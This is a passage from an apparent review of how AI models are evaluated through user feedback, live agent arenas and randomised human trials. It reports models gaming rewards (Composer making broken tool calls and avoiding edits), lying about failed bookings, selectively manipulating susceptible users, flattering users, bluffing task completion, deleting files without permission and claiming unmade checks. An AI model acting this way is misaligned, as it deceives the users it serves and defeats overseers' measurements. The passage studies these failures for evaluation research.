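Both of those experiments used old logs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on feedback from current users. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its offline evaluations, including its own benchmark of software tasks, and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. A round takes about five hours.

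In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because programmers can run the code and will usually remove what doesn't work. But these measures are close to the rewards Cursor trained on, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Faster replies may also have pleased users, as Chai's experiments with delays suggest. The offline evaluations were a more independent check, but Cursor describes them as a way to catch declines and reports no gains on them.

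Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward function never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less.

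Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because real users want their work done. This is plausible for faults that users can see. Their example of the clarifying questions is less reassuring. They credit monitoring with catching the problem, and each question may have seemed reasonable to the user who received it.

### Models trained to please simulated users

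Users may give high ratings to responses whose faults they can't see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go by training models for the approval of users simulated by other language models. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels.

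In one set-up, the model tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, and the model learned to give it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with users' opinions, even extreme ones. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

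The model could also limit this behaviour to a small group of users. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the first group and gave appropriate advice to the second. Treating the groups differently earned the most approval, so the behaviour could arise without anyone intending harm. The result also held when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

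This kind of harm is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with such users, and a benchmark whose questions include no personal background might contain none. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

The experiments show that training for approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely this is in a real product. The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behavior, and the simulated users reliably rewarded it. They admit that one set-up, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The GPT-4o update provides evidence from real users, but of a cruder behavior, since the model flattered people in general rather than targeting particular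 users.

The size of the susceptible group is also uncertain. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a far smaller share than 2%. Mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought the company might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

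### Proposed remedies

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training data to each round. The therapy model remained harmful even when this made up 75% of the data. Its scores on safety benchmarks improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the added data had made the model safe.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking. In the therapy experiment, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini had judged acceptable.

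Filtering seems to work better against noise than against flattery. In their comparison with ChatGPT, Jin and colleagues' method gained 23.4 points when the data was filtered for quality and only 2.5 when it wasn't. The filter removed poor prompts, as well as revisions that a reward model scored below the original response. If that reward model gave flattery high scores, the filter would let flattering revisions through.

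A stricter approach would count approval only when a reply is good enough in other ways. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for replies with a high helpfulness score, though they did not test this. In the example with two replies, a minimum quality of 0.8 would exclude the flattering one no matter how much weight approval had. This approach depends on a good measure of quality that does not itself reward flattery.

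In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Whether that would help depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Counting return visits would have favoured HH, because people came back to it more often. Tests for sycophancy are more promising because they don't depend on whether users enjoy it, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully solving the problem would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

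There is some evidence of progress since then. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October 2025, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The comparison also doesn't show which of OpenAI's changes caused the improvement.

Some users complained that the safer model was colder. That same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

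## Measuring agents during users' real work

Users have much more to judge in an agent's work than in a single reply. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to find every email from her landlord, arrange them in a timeline, look up her state's rules on notice and draft an objection to the eviction. The agent might work for half an hour, run dozens of searches and stop halfway to ask her a question.

### Why votes suit long tasks poorly

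The tenant would need two agents to each do the whole job before she could vote. That would double the cost and the amount she has to read. Some steps can also happen only once, since she wouldn't want both agents to email the landlord.

She would also want to guide the agents as they work. If agent A ignores the attachments and agent B gets a date wrong, they need different corrections, and from then on they are working on different tasks. Sending both agents the same correction would keep the comparison fair but confuse the one that hadn't made the mistake. Her final vote would cover the search, the timeline, the legal research and the letter without showing which of these made her prefer one agent. She also couldn't easily tell whether either agent had missed an email.

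Votes work better when the job is short or the user can inspect the result. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer for the user. Two anonymous agents did each task in matched environments on cloud computers. The resulting ranking differed strikingly from those of fixed benchmarks. With about 367 comparisons per agent, the margin of error on a win rate is roughly 5 percentage points, so chance could explain swaps between agents with similar win rates but not large reversals. Voters cared most about whether the agent got the task right. They also favoured agents that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when the agents completed about the same amount of work.

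On DSArena, the site where people compare complete data analyses, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sun and colleagues found that analyses that took longer to run were more likely to win, even after allowing for which model produced them. Users chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than three LLM judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges favoured analyses with more tool calls and generated files, and their explanations emphasised validation and consistent numbers.

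Correctness seems to have mattered more in Computer Agent Arena than in DSArena. One likely reason is that people can see whether an agent changed the right setting, but not whether it chose the right statistical test.

### Comparing models without a vote

In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models without asking users to compare them. Arena randomly assigns one model to each session in the site's Agent Mode, and the user works with it for as long as the job takes. Arena doesn't reveal the model's name, even after the user gives feedback. It scores each session on several signals, such as whether the user approved the result.

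This is an A/B test with dozens of versions instead of two, so a large difference in results probably comes from the models rather than from their users or tasks.

The model being tested is the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. Arena calls its method "causal tracing" and plans to randomise other parts of the agent too, such as its tools and instructions, so that it can estimate the effect of each part separately. The first leaderboard varied only the orchestrator. In that case, the estimated effect of model *m* on one signal is

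effect of *m* = *Ȳₘ* − (*Ȳ*₁ + *Ȳ*₂ + … + *Ȳₖ*) / *k*

where *k* is the number of models in the pool and *Ȳₘ* is the average result of the sessions that model *m* handled:

*Ȳₘ* = Σ*wᵢYᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

*Yᵢ* is the result of session *i*, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight *wᵢ* is larger for recent sessions, so that the ranking stays current as Arena adds models and users' tasks change. Arena computes the effect separately for each signal, with a 95% margin of error, and averages the effects to get the overall score.

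Suppose three models succeed in 62%, 55% and 48% of their sessions. The average is 55%, so their effects are +7, 0 and −7 points. Adding a fourth model with a 35% success rate lowers the average to 50%.

| Success rate | Effect in a pool of three | Effect in a pool of four |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | +7 | +12 |
| 55% | 0 | +5 |
| 48% | −7 | −2 |
| 35% | – | −15 |

The first three models each gained 5 points without getting any better. Arena warns users about this effect. The order of the models and the gaps between them stay the same, so the difference between two models' scores on the same day is more informative than either score alone. When a model is listed at several effort settings, each listing counts separately in the average, so a company can shift every model's score by having more settings listed.

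The formula counts each model once, however many sessions it handled. If Arena sent 80% of sessions to the best of the three original models and 10% to each of the others, 59.9% of all sessions would succeed. The best model's lead over that figure would be 2 points instead of 7, simply because it was used more.

On Arena's leaderboard of 13 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 at high effort scored +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol +10.86%. These scores average several signals, so they don't mean that users confirmed 12 more completed tasks in every 100. The leaderboard drew on 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, or about 36,600 per model. If every session produced a clear success or failure, the margin on a success rate near 50% would be about half a point. If only 5% of sessions did, the margin would be about 2.3 points, more than the gap between those two models.

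Random assignment also doesn't remove the bias caused by dissatisfied users leaving without rating. If a model takes so long to fail that many of these users leave before they can click "disapprove", it will look better than an equally good model that fails quickly.

A similar problem arises when a session breaks down. If a response seems likely to fail and leave the session unusable, Arena's system may switch to another model so that the user can continue. A fair analysis has to count that failure against the model first assigned, because leaving such sessions out would favor the models that fail most often.

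### What people asked the agents to do

In one week around the launch, people gave the agents 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Arena sorted the tasks by type, and the six largest groups made up about two-thirds of them.

| Type of task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and looking things up | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Work with images and video | 10.2% |
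| Creating documents | 9.1% |
| Debugging code | 8.9% |

About a quarter of the tasks were programming, compared with 4.2% of messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. The tasks people give an agent differ from the questions they ask a chatbot, and Arena's visitors may not be typical agent users.

Agents used at least one tool in 75.6% of sessions. They ran commands in Bash, a program for controlling a computer with typed instructions, in 41.1% of sessions and searched the web in 27.1%. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and more than 3,400 sessions had very long chains of calls. In about 8% of sessions, the model was reading at least a million tokens by the last turn. Users downloaded files from their workspaces more than 50,000 times during the week. The heaviest sessions included work on an autopilot for an underwater vehicle and a website of live sports schedules.

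The records also show that users handed over a whole job in most opening messages, but after the agent's first response they took back control far more often than they gave it more freedom. A test that sends an agent one instruction and grades the final result would miss most of this exchange.

Live sessions also show how much a model costs to use. Arena measures the cost of each completed task rather than the price per token. It found that some models with low token prices were expensive per task because they took more steps or their users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

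### The five original signals and their replacements

The June leaderboard averaged five signals. Arena's help page, updated on 18 November 2026, lists four, weighted equally. Arena had redefined two of them in the autumn.

| Signal in June | How Arena scored it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task | Task Completion, scored the same way |
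| Praise vs. complaint | A success if messages of praise outnumbered complaints | No change |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | A score for every turn that Arena can judge, with more weight on repeated corrections |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after its own error before one worked | Bash Reliability: how often the agent's commands fail through its own fault |
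| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No longer part of the overall score |

The help page doesn't fully match the changelog. It still describes Steerability as the success of the response after a correction, and in one place describes Bash Reliability as the number of retries after an error. The changelog's definitions are probably current, since they are more detailed and explain what was wrong with the old ones.

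The old Steerability score could favour a worse agent because it counted only turns where something had already gone wrong. Suppose agent A makes 5 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 3 of them when the user points them out, while agent B makes 30 and fixes 24. A would score 60% and B 80%, although A left two mistakes unfixed and B left six. Models differ in how often things go wrong, so the counted turns were not comparable across models even though Arena had assigned the sessions at random. Scoring every turn solves most of this problem. It also favours the newest models, which is fair because they need fewer corrections.

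Bash recovery had the same flaw, because it gave no credit to an agent that never made an error. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the command was unrelated to the failure. The simple rules for detecting failures wrongly flagged searches that had correctly found nothing, and they missed errors in one part of a chain of commands when a later part hid them. In October, Arena replaced the rules with an LLM judge that assesses what each command was for, what happened and what caused any error. Many models' scores shifted as a result, so a change in this signal between summer and late autumn may reflect the new definition rather than the model.

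### Opinions and error messages

Task Completion, Praise vs. Complaint and Steerability depend on what the user thinks of the work. Bash Reliability, like tool hallucination before it, depends on how the computer responds to the agent's commands. With equal weights, the user's opinion made up 60% of the overall score in June and makes up 75% now.

Tool hallucination was also the most objective of the five, because a program can check a tool's name against a list. Bash Reliability now needs a language model to decide who caused each error. This is probably more accurate than the old rules, but the model can also make mistakes.

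An agent can't influence the computer's response by being charming or confident. But the response is evidence only about the commands, so it can miss mistakes in the finished work. If an agent's program adds up the tenant's rent payments but leaves out a month, it may run without an error and still give the wrong total. A good programmer might also cause many errors while testing a difficult idea. Most sessions in the June sample involved no Bash commands, so this signal can't measure how well an agent handled those sessions.

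The signals can rank models differently. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. (The site had by then switched from percentages to points.) On Task Completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher, with 1,346 points to Fable's 1,338. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable averaged about 1,537 on the other three. A typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, both at maximum effort. Someone who mainly wants users to confirm that the job is done could therefore choose Sonnet for about a quarter of the price, but anyone who wants fewer corrections or failed commands would need to check the rankings for those signals.

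### What approval misses

An agent can earn approval by claiming to have done work it hasn't. Arena found that when a request had several parts, agents usually covered them all but sometimes left one incomplete. More rarely, an agent could have mentioned the missing part but presented the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

Bluffing can raise an agent's approval rate. Suppose one agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks and admits it failed the rest. Another finishes 55, falsely claims to have finished 20 more, and convinces the user in half of those cases. If all users honestly report whether they think their task was done, the first agent gets 60% approval and the second gets 65%.

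In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It covers three kinds of failure, as Arena defines them:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something beyond the user's request or permissions.
- **False attribution:** the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

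All three can leave evidence in the session record. A reviewer can compare the agent's actions with what the user allowed, its statements about the user with what the user wrote, and its final report with the commands it ran. The tenant, for instance, might read that the agent had checked the filing deadline on the court's website. The record would show whether it had opened the site, but she would have little reason to look.

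GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models in the index, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made. A user might notice a missing file and complain, and the ordinary signals would then catch the problem too, but it is much harder for a user to notice that a model skipped a check.

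These failures matter more as agents get access to more of people's work. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect code repositories to Agent Mode since August and services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar since late October. The first Alignment Index came out before users could connect their email, so it doesn't show how agents behave with access to an inbox.

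### How far to trust the detection

With 90,000 sessions and 27 models, the index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If 2% of a model's sessions contain a deceptive completion, the margin of error from sampling is about half a percentage point. Mistakes in detecting deceptive completions could cause a larger error.

Suppose an LLM judge catches 90% of deceptive completions and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. For a model with a true deception rate of 2%, it would flag 2.78% of sessions, and about 35% of those flags would be false. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it would flag 1.89%. The judge would rank the two models correctly but understate the difference between them. A model that never deceived users would still appear to do so in 1% of sessions.

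The ranking of models is reliable only if the judge makes similar mistakes about every model. Arena found in September that LLM judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people pick them. This bias may be smaller when a judge decides whether an agent broke a rule, because that is a different task from choosing the better reply. It is still a good reason to compare judges from several companies and have people review a sample of their decisions.

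Some cases are hard to classify. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes old drafts, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had permission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a judge that follows a written procedure for each kind of misbehaviour. The judge records whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. A case counts as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. The researchers refined the procedure mainly to avoid false accusations. Separating severe cases from doubtful ones makes the results more useful than a single failure rate, because one deleted project can matter more than many exaggerated progress reports.

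Each live session happens only once, so it can't show how often the same request would lead to the same failure. Offline tests can measure this by repeating requests. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that when Arena tried each of 735 dangerous requests five times on 15 open-weight models, the average compliance rate rose from about 15% to 28.8%.

Even a perfect judge of these three failures would miss honest mistakes. If the tenant's agent opened the court's website but misread the deadline, its report would match the record and the tenant would probably approve the letter, so neither index would count the mistake as a failure.

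## Experiments that measure what people achieve with a model

A researcher could catch mistakes like the misread deadline by giving many people the same eviction problem, choosing at random who may use a model, and checking the date each person writes down against the deadline the researcher already knows. Such an experiment combines the answer key of a benchmark with the real users of live evaluation.

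### The person, the model and the two together

The full design has three conditions: people work without the model, the model works without people, and people work with the model. Suppose 40% of people find the right deadline using their usual sources, the model finds it 90% of the time when it gets the whole problem at once, and 55% of people find it with the model's help. The model improves people's results by 15 percentage points, but it scores 35 points higher alone than people do with its help. A benchmark would measure only the 90%, and a company's A/B test would usually have no group without a model and no answer key.

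An experiment would exaggerate the model's value if the condition without the model allowed no help at all, because the tenant would otherwise search the web or ask a friend.

Researchers can randomise either people or tasks. When they randomise people, each person works only with the model or only without it. Nothing people learn from the model can then affect their work without it, but the study needs many people because abilities vary. When researchers randomise tasks, each person does some with the model and some without, so differences between people largely cancel and a much smaller group can be enough.

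### The Oxford study of medical self-assessment

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial with 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance.

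The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source. Most of the control group used a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines figures from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* and The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

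| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a model named a relevant condition less often than people without one. The study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, told Science News that the difference is statistically meaningful. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

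The models' lead over people was also much smaller for choosing a course of action than for naming conditions. Llama 3 almost always named a relevant condition, but it chose the right response less than half the time, only about six percentage points more often than people with a search engine. The 94.9% average for naming conditions therefore overstates how useful the models were, since for someone with a dangerous headache, going to hospital matters more than knowing what the condition is called.

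Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the scores the models achieved alone are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise and experience of language models probably wrote the queries. This is a fair reason to doubt that an ordinary user could have achieved 95%, but it doesn't affect the more important result, which is the comparison between people with a model and people without one.

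The study also compared participants' results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' MedQA scores were higher than the participants' scores in 26 of 30 comparisons. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA while the participants using it scored below 20%.

### Where the information was lost

According to heise online, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but in only 65% to 73% of the transcripts of their conversations with participants, a drop of 22 to 30 points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, at least another 30 points lower. If some participants thought of a relevant condition themselves, as they may have, even more of the models' correct suggestions went unused.

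Much of the early loss came from what participants typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or incorrect information. In one, Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant had not said where the pain was, which a doctor would have asked.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" got the correct advice to seek help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could kill someone with this condition. Mahdi says nobody knows why the replies differed so much. One plausible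 reason is the missing word "suddenly", since a sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. If so, the participant left out a fact without knowing it was crucial, and GPT-4o didn't prompt them for it.

The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The Decoder reports that the models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation and participants adopted about 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. In *Bot-ched advice*, Blackburn (2025) adds that models often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but the person no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the chat. The models also mixed good advice with bad, and participants had no way to tell them apart.

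### ChatBench

The Oxford study used ten scenarios, too few to show which kinds of question have the largest drop in accuracy when a person is involved. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) used 396 questions from MMLU in *ChatBench*, covering conceptual physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics. They removed questions with known errors, then recruited 650 online workers for the main study.

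Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the workers had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while the others could use it immediately. All workers had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. Everyone received $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

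The researchers also tested the models alone, collecting 50 answers to every question from each model. When the models could reply only with the letter of an option, as many benchmarks require, their accuracy in a subject differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the original difference therefore came from the test format rather than the users.

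GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's when both answered freely, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama, or 5 points higher if they had tried the questions first. A company that looked only at the models' own scores would overestimate the benefit of paying for the larger model.

On individual questions, the model's accuracy alone also did not predict people's accuracy with it well, and the correlation was about 0.45. Noise explains only part of this, because Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if people had been as accurate with the model as it was alone.

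The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations and find out why the workers hadn't. The worker entered the question nearly word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. The researchers then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times but a worker using it got wrong.

| What the model told workers who then answered wrongly | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
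|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Most of these errors therefore began before the worker had a correct answer to accept or reject. Many workers had asked a question that was related to the problem but different from it, often leaving out information the problem required. In the Oxford study, at least as much of the loss came after the model had named the right condition as before. The kind of task may explain the contrast, since a worker with a maths problem can usually copy the answer, while an Oxford participant had to choose among several conditions that all sounded possible.

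People working with a model sometimes did better than the model alone, especially with Llama, the weaker model. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 57%. Users sometimes recognised mistakes in the model's reasoning, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

Unlike the Oxford participants, the workers benefited overall. Among those who tried a question first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to abandon 10% of their right ones. If those rates applied to everyone, a person who gets a share *u* of questions right alone would get

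0.90*u* + 0.54(1 − *u*)

with the chatbot. Someone who scores 50% alone would rise to 72%, but someone who scores about 84% would gain nothing, and anyone better would do worse. The rates surely vary between people, and an expert might keep more of their right answers. Still, the calculation shows why results from beginners may not apply to experts.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether a language model playing the user could replace the workers. They compared its accuracy with real users' accuracy on held-out questions.

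| Method of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model alone, with free answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone did. It didn't make the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Simulated patients in the Oxford study also did better than real ones. Training the simulator on ChatBench conversations improved its predictions, but for Llama they were only slightly more accurate than testing the model alone, and the training data came from people doing the same task.

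### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial of expert programmers doing their own work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

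The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they had defined every task before the flip, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting one task into several. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They received $150 an hour, recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes reviewers requested.

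The effect of AI is

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

METR estimated *S* at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, after adjusting for the forecast difficulty of each task. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers expected such a task to take 76 minutes with AI before they started, and afterwards believed it had taken 80.

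Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. When programmers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, which fits the idea that experts have less to gain from it.

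Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' familiarity with them and the model's unreliability. They warn that the sample is too small to test each one properly. Some participants said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster.

The trial did not measure the models working alone on the same tasks, but Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects. The agents typically left out documentation or tests and broke the projects' style rules. If so, an automatic test of the main function would have passed work that a programmer still had to finish.

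This trial is direct evidence against using people's impressions to measure how much time a model saves them. A programmer in it could honestly have given the tool a thumbs-up for saving time while it was slowing them down. The trial is much weaker evidence about programming in general, because 16 experts working on mature software are an unusual group, and METR expected that better models might reverse the result.

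### What happened with newer tools

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks, and many programmers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

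METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose every task takes the same time without AI, and AI saves 5% of that time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three. It saves 21.5% overall. If programmers submit only the tasks where it saves 5%, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Randomisation makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't show how much time AI would save on tasks that programmers never submitted.

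METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Some of this selection had already affected the 2025 trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The trial may therefore have measured a larger slowdown than it would have if that person had submitted all their work. Based on the 2026 data, AI probably saved these programmers more time by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

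Meanwhile, people's own estimates had become very optimistic. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. This comparison is limited because the two groups were different and value isn't the same as speed. However, METR's staff, who knew about the gap between impressions and measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

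### Studying programmers who choose their own tools

As it becomes harder to persuade people to work without AI, researchers can instead study people who chose when to start using it. These observational studies can cover far more people over a longer period, but they have to separate the effect of AI from differences between those who adopt it and those who don't.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been accepted) per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

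AI didn't necessarily cause all of that rise. Early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI, so He and colleagues compared each programmer with their own past. They also adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is a 25% rise (1.5/1.2) rather than 50%.

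Their main estimate is that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI and kept growing with use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly convincing, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

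The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing. A programmer with a lot of work suited to AI would both use it more and produce more, so the light users might not triple their output by using AI more.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the opposite of what would happen if programmers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's target for pull requests. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss problems that take longer to appear.

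*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. Their output rose, but review times, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster.

The results from the company studied by He and colleagues also help to explain METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on old projects. At the company, AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance.

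### From written code to finished software

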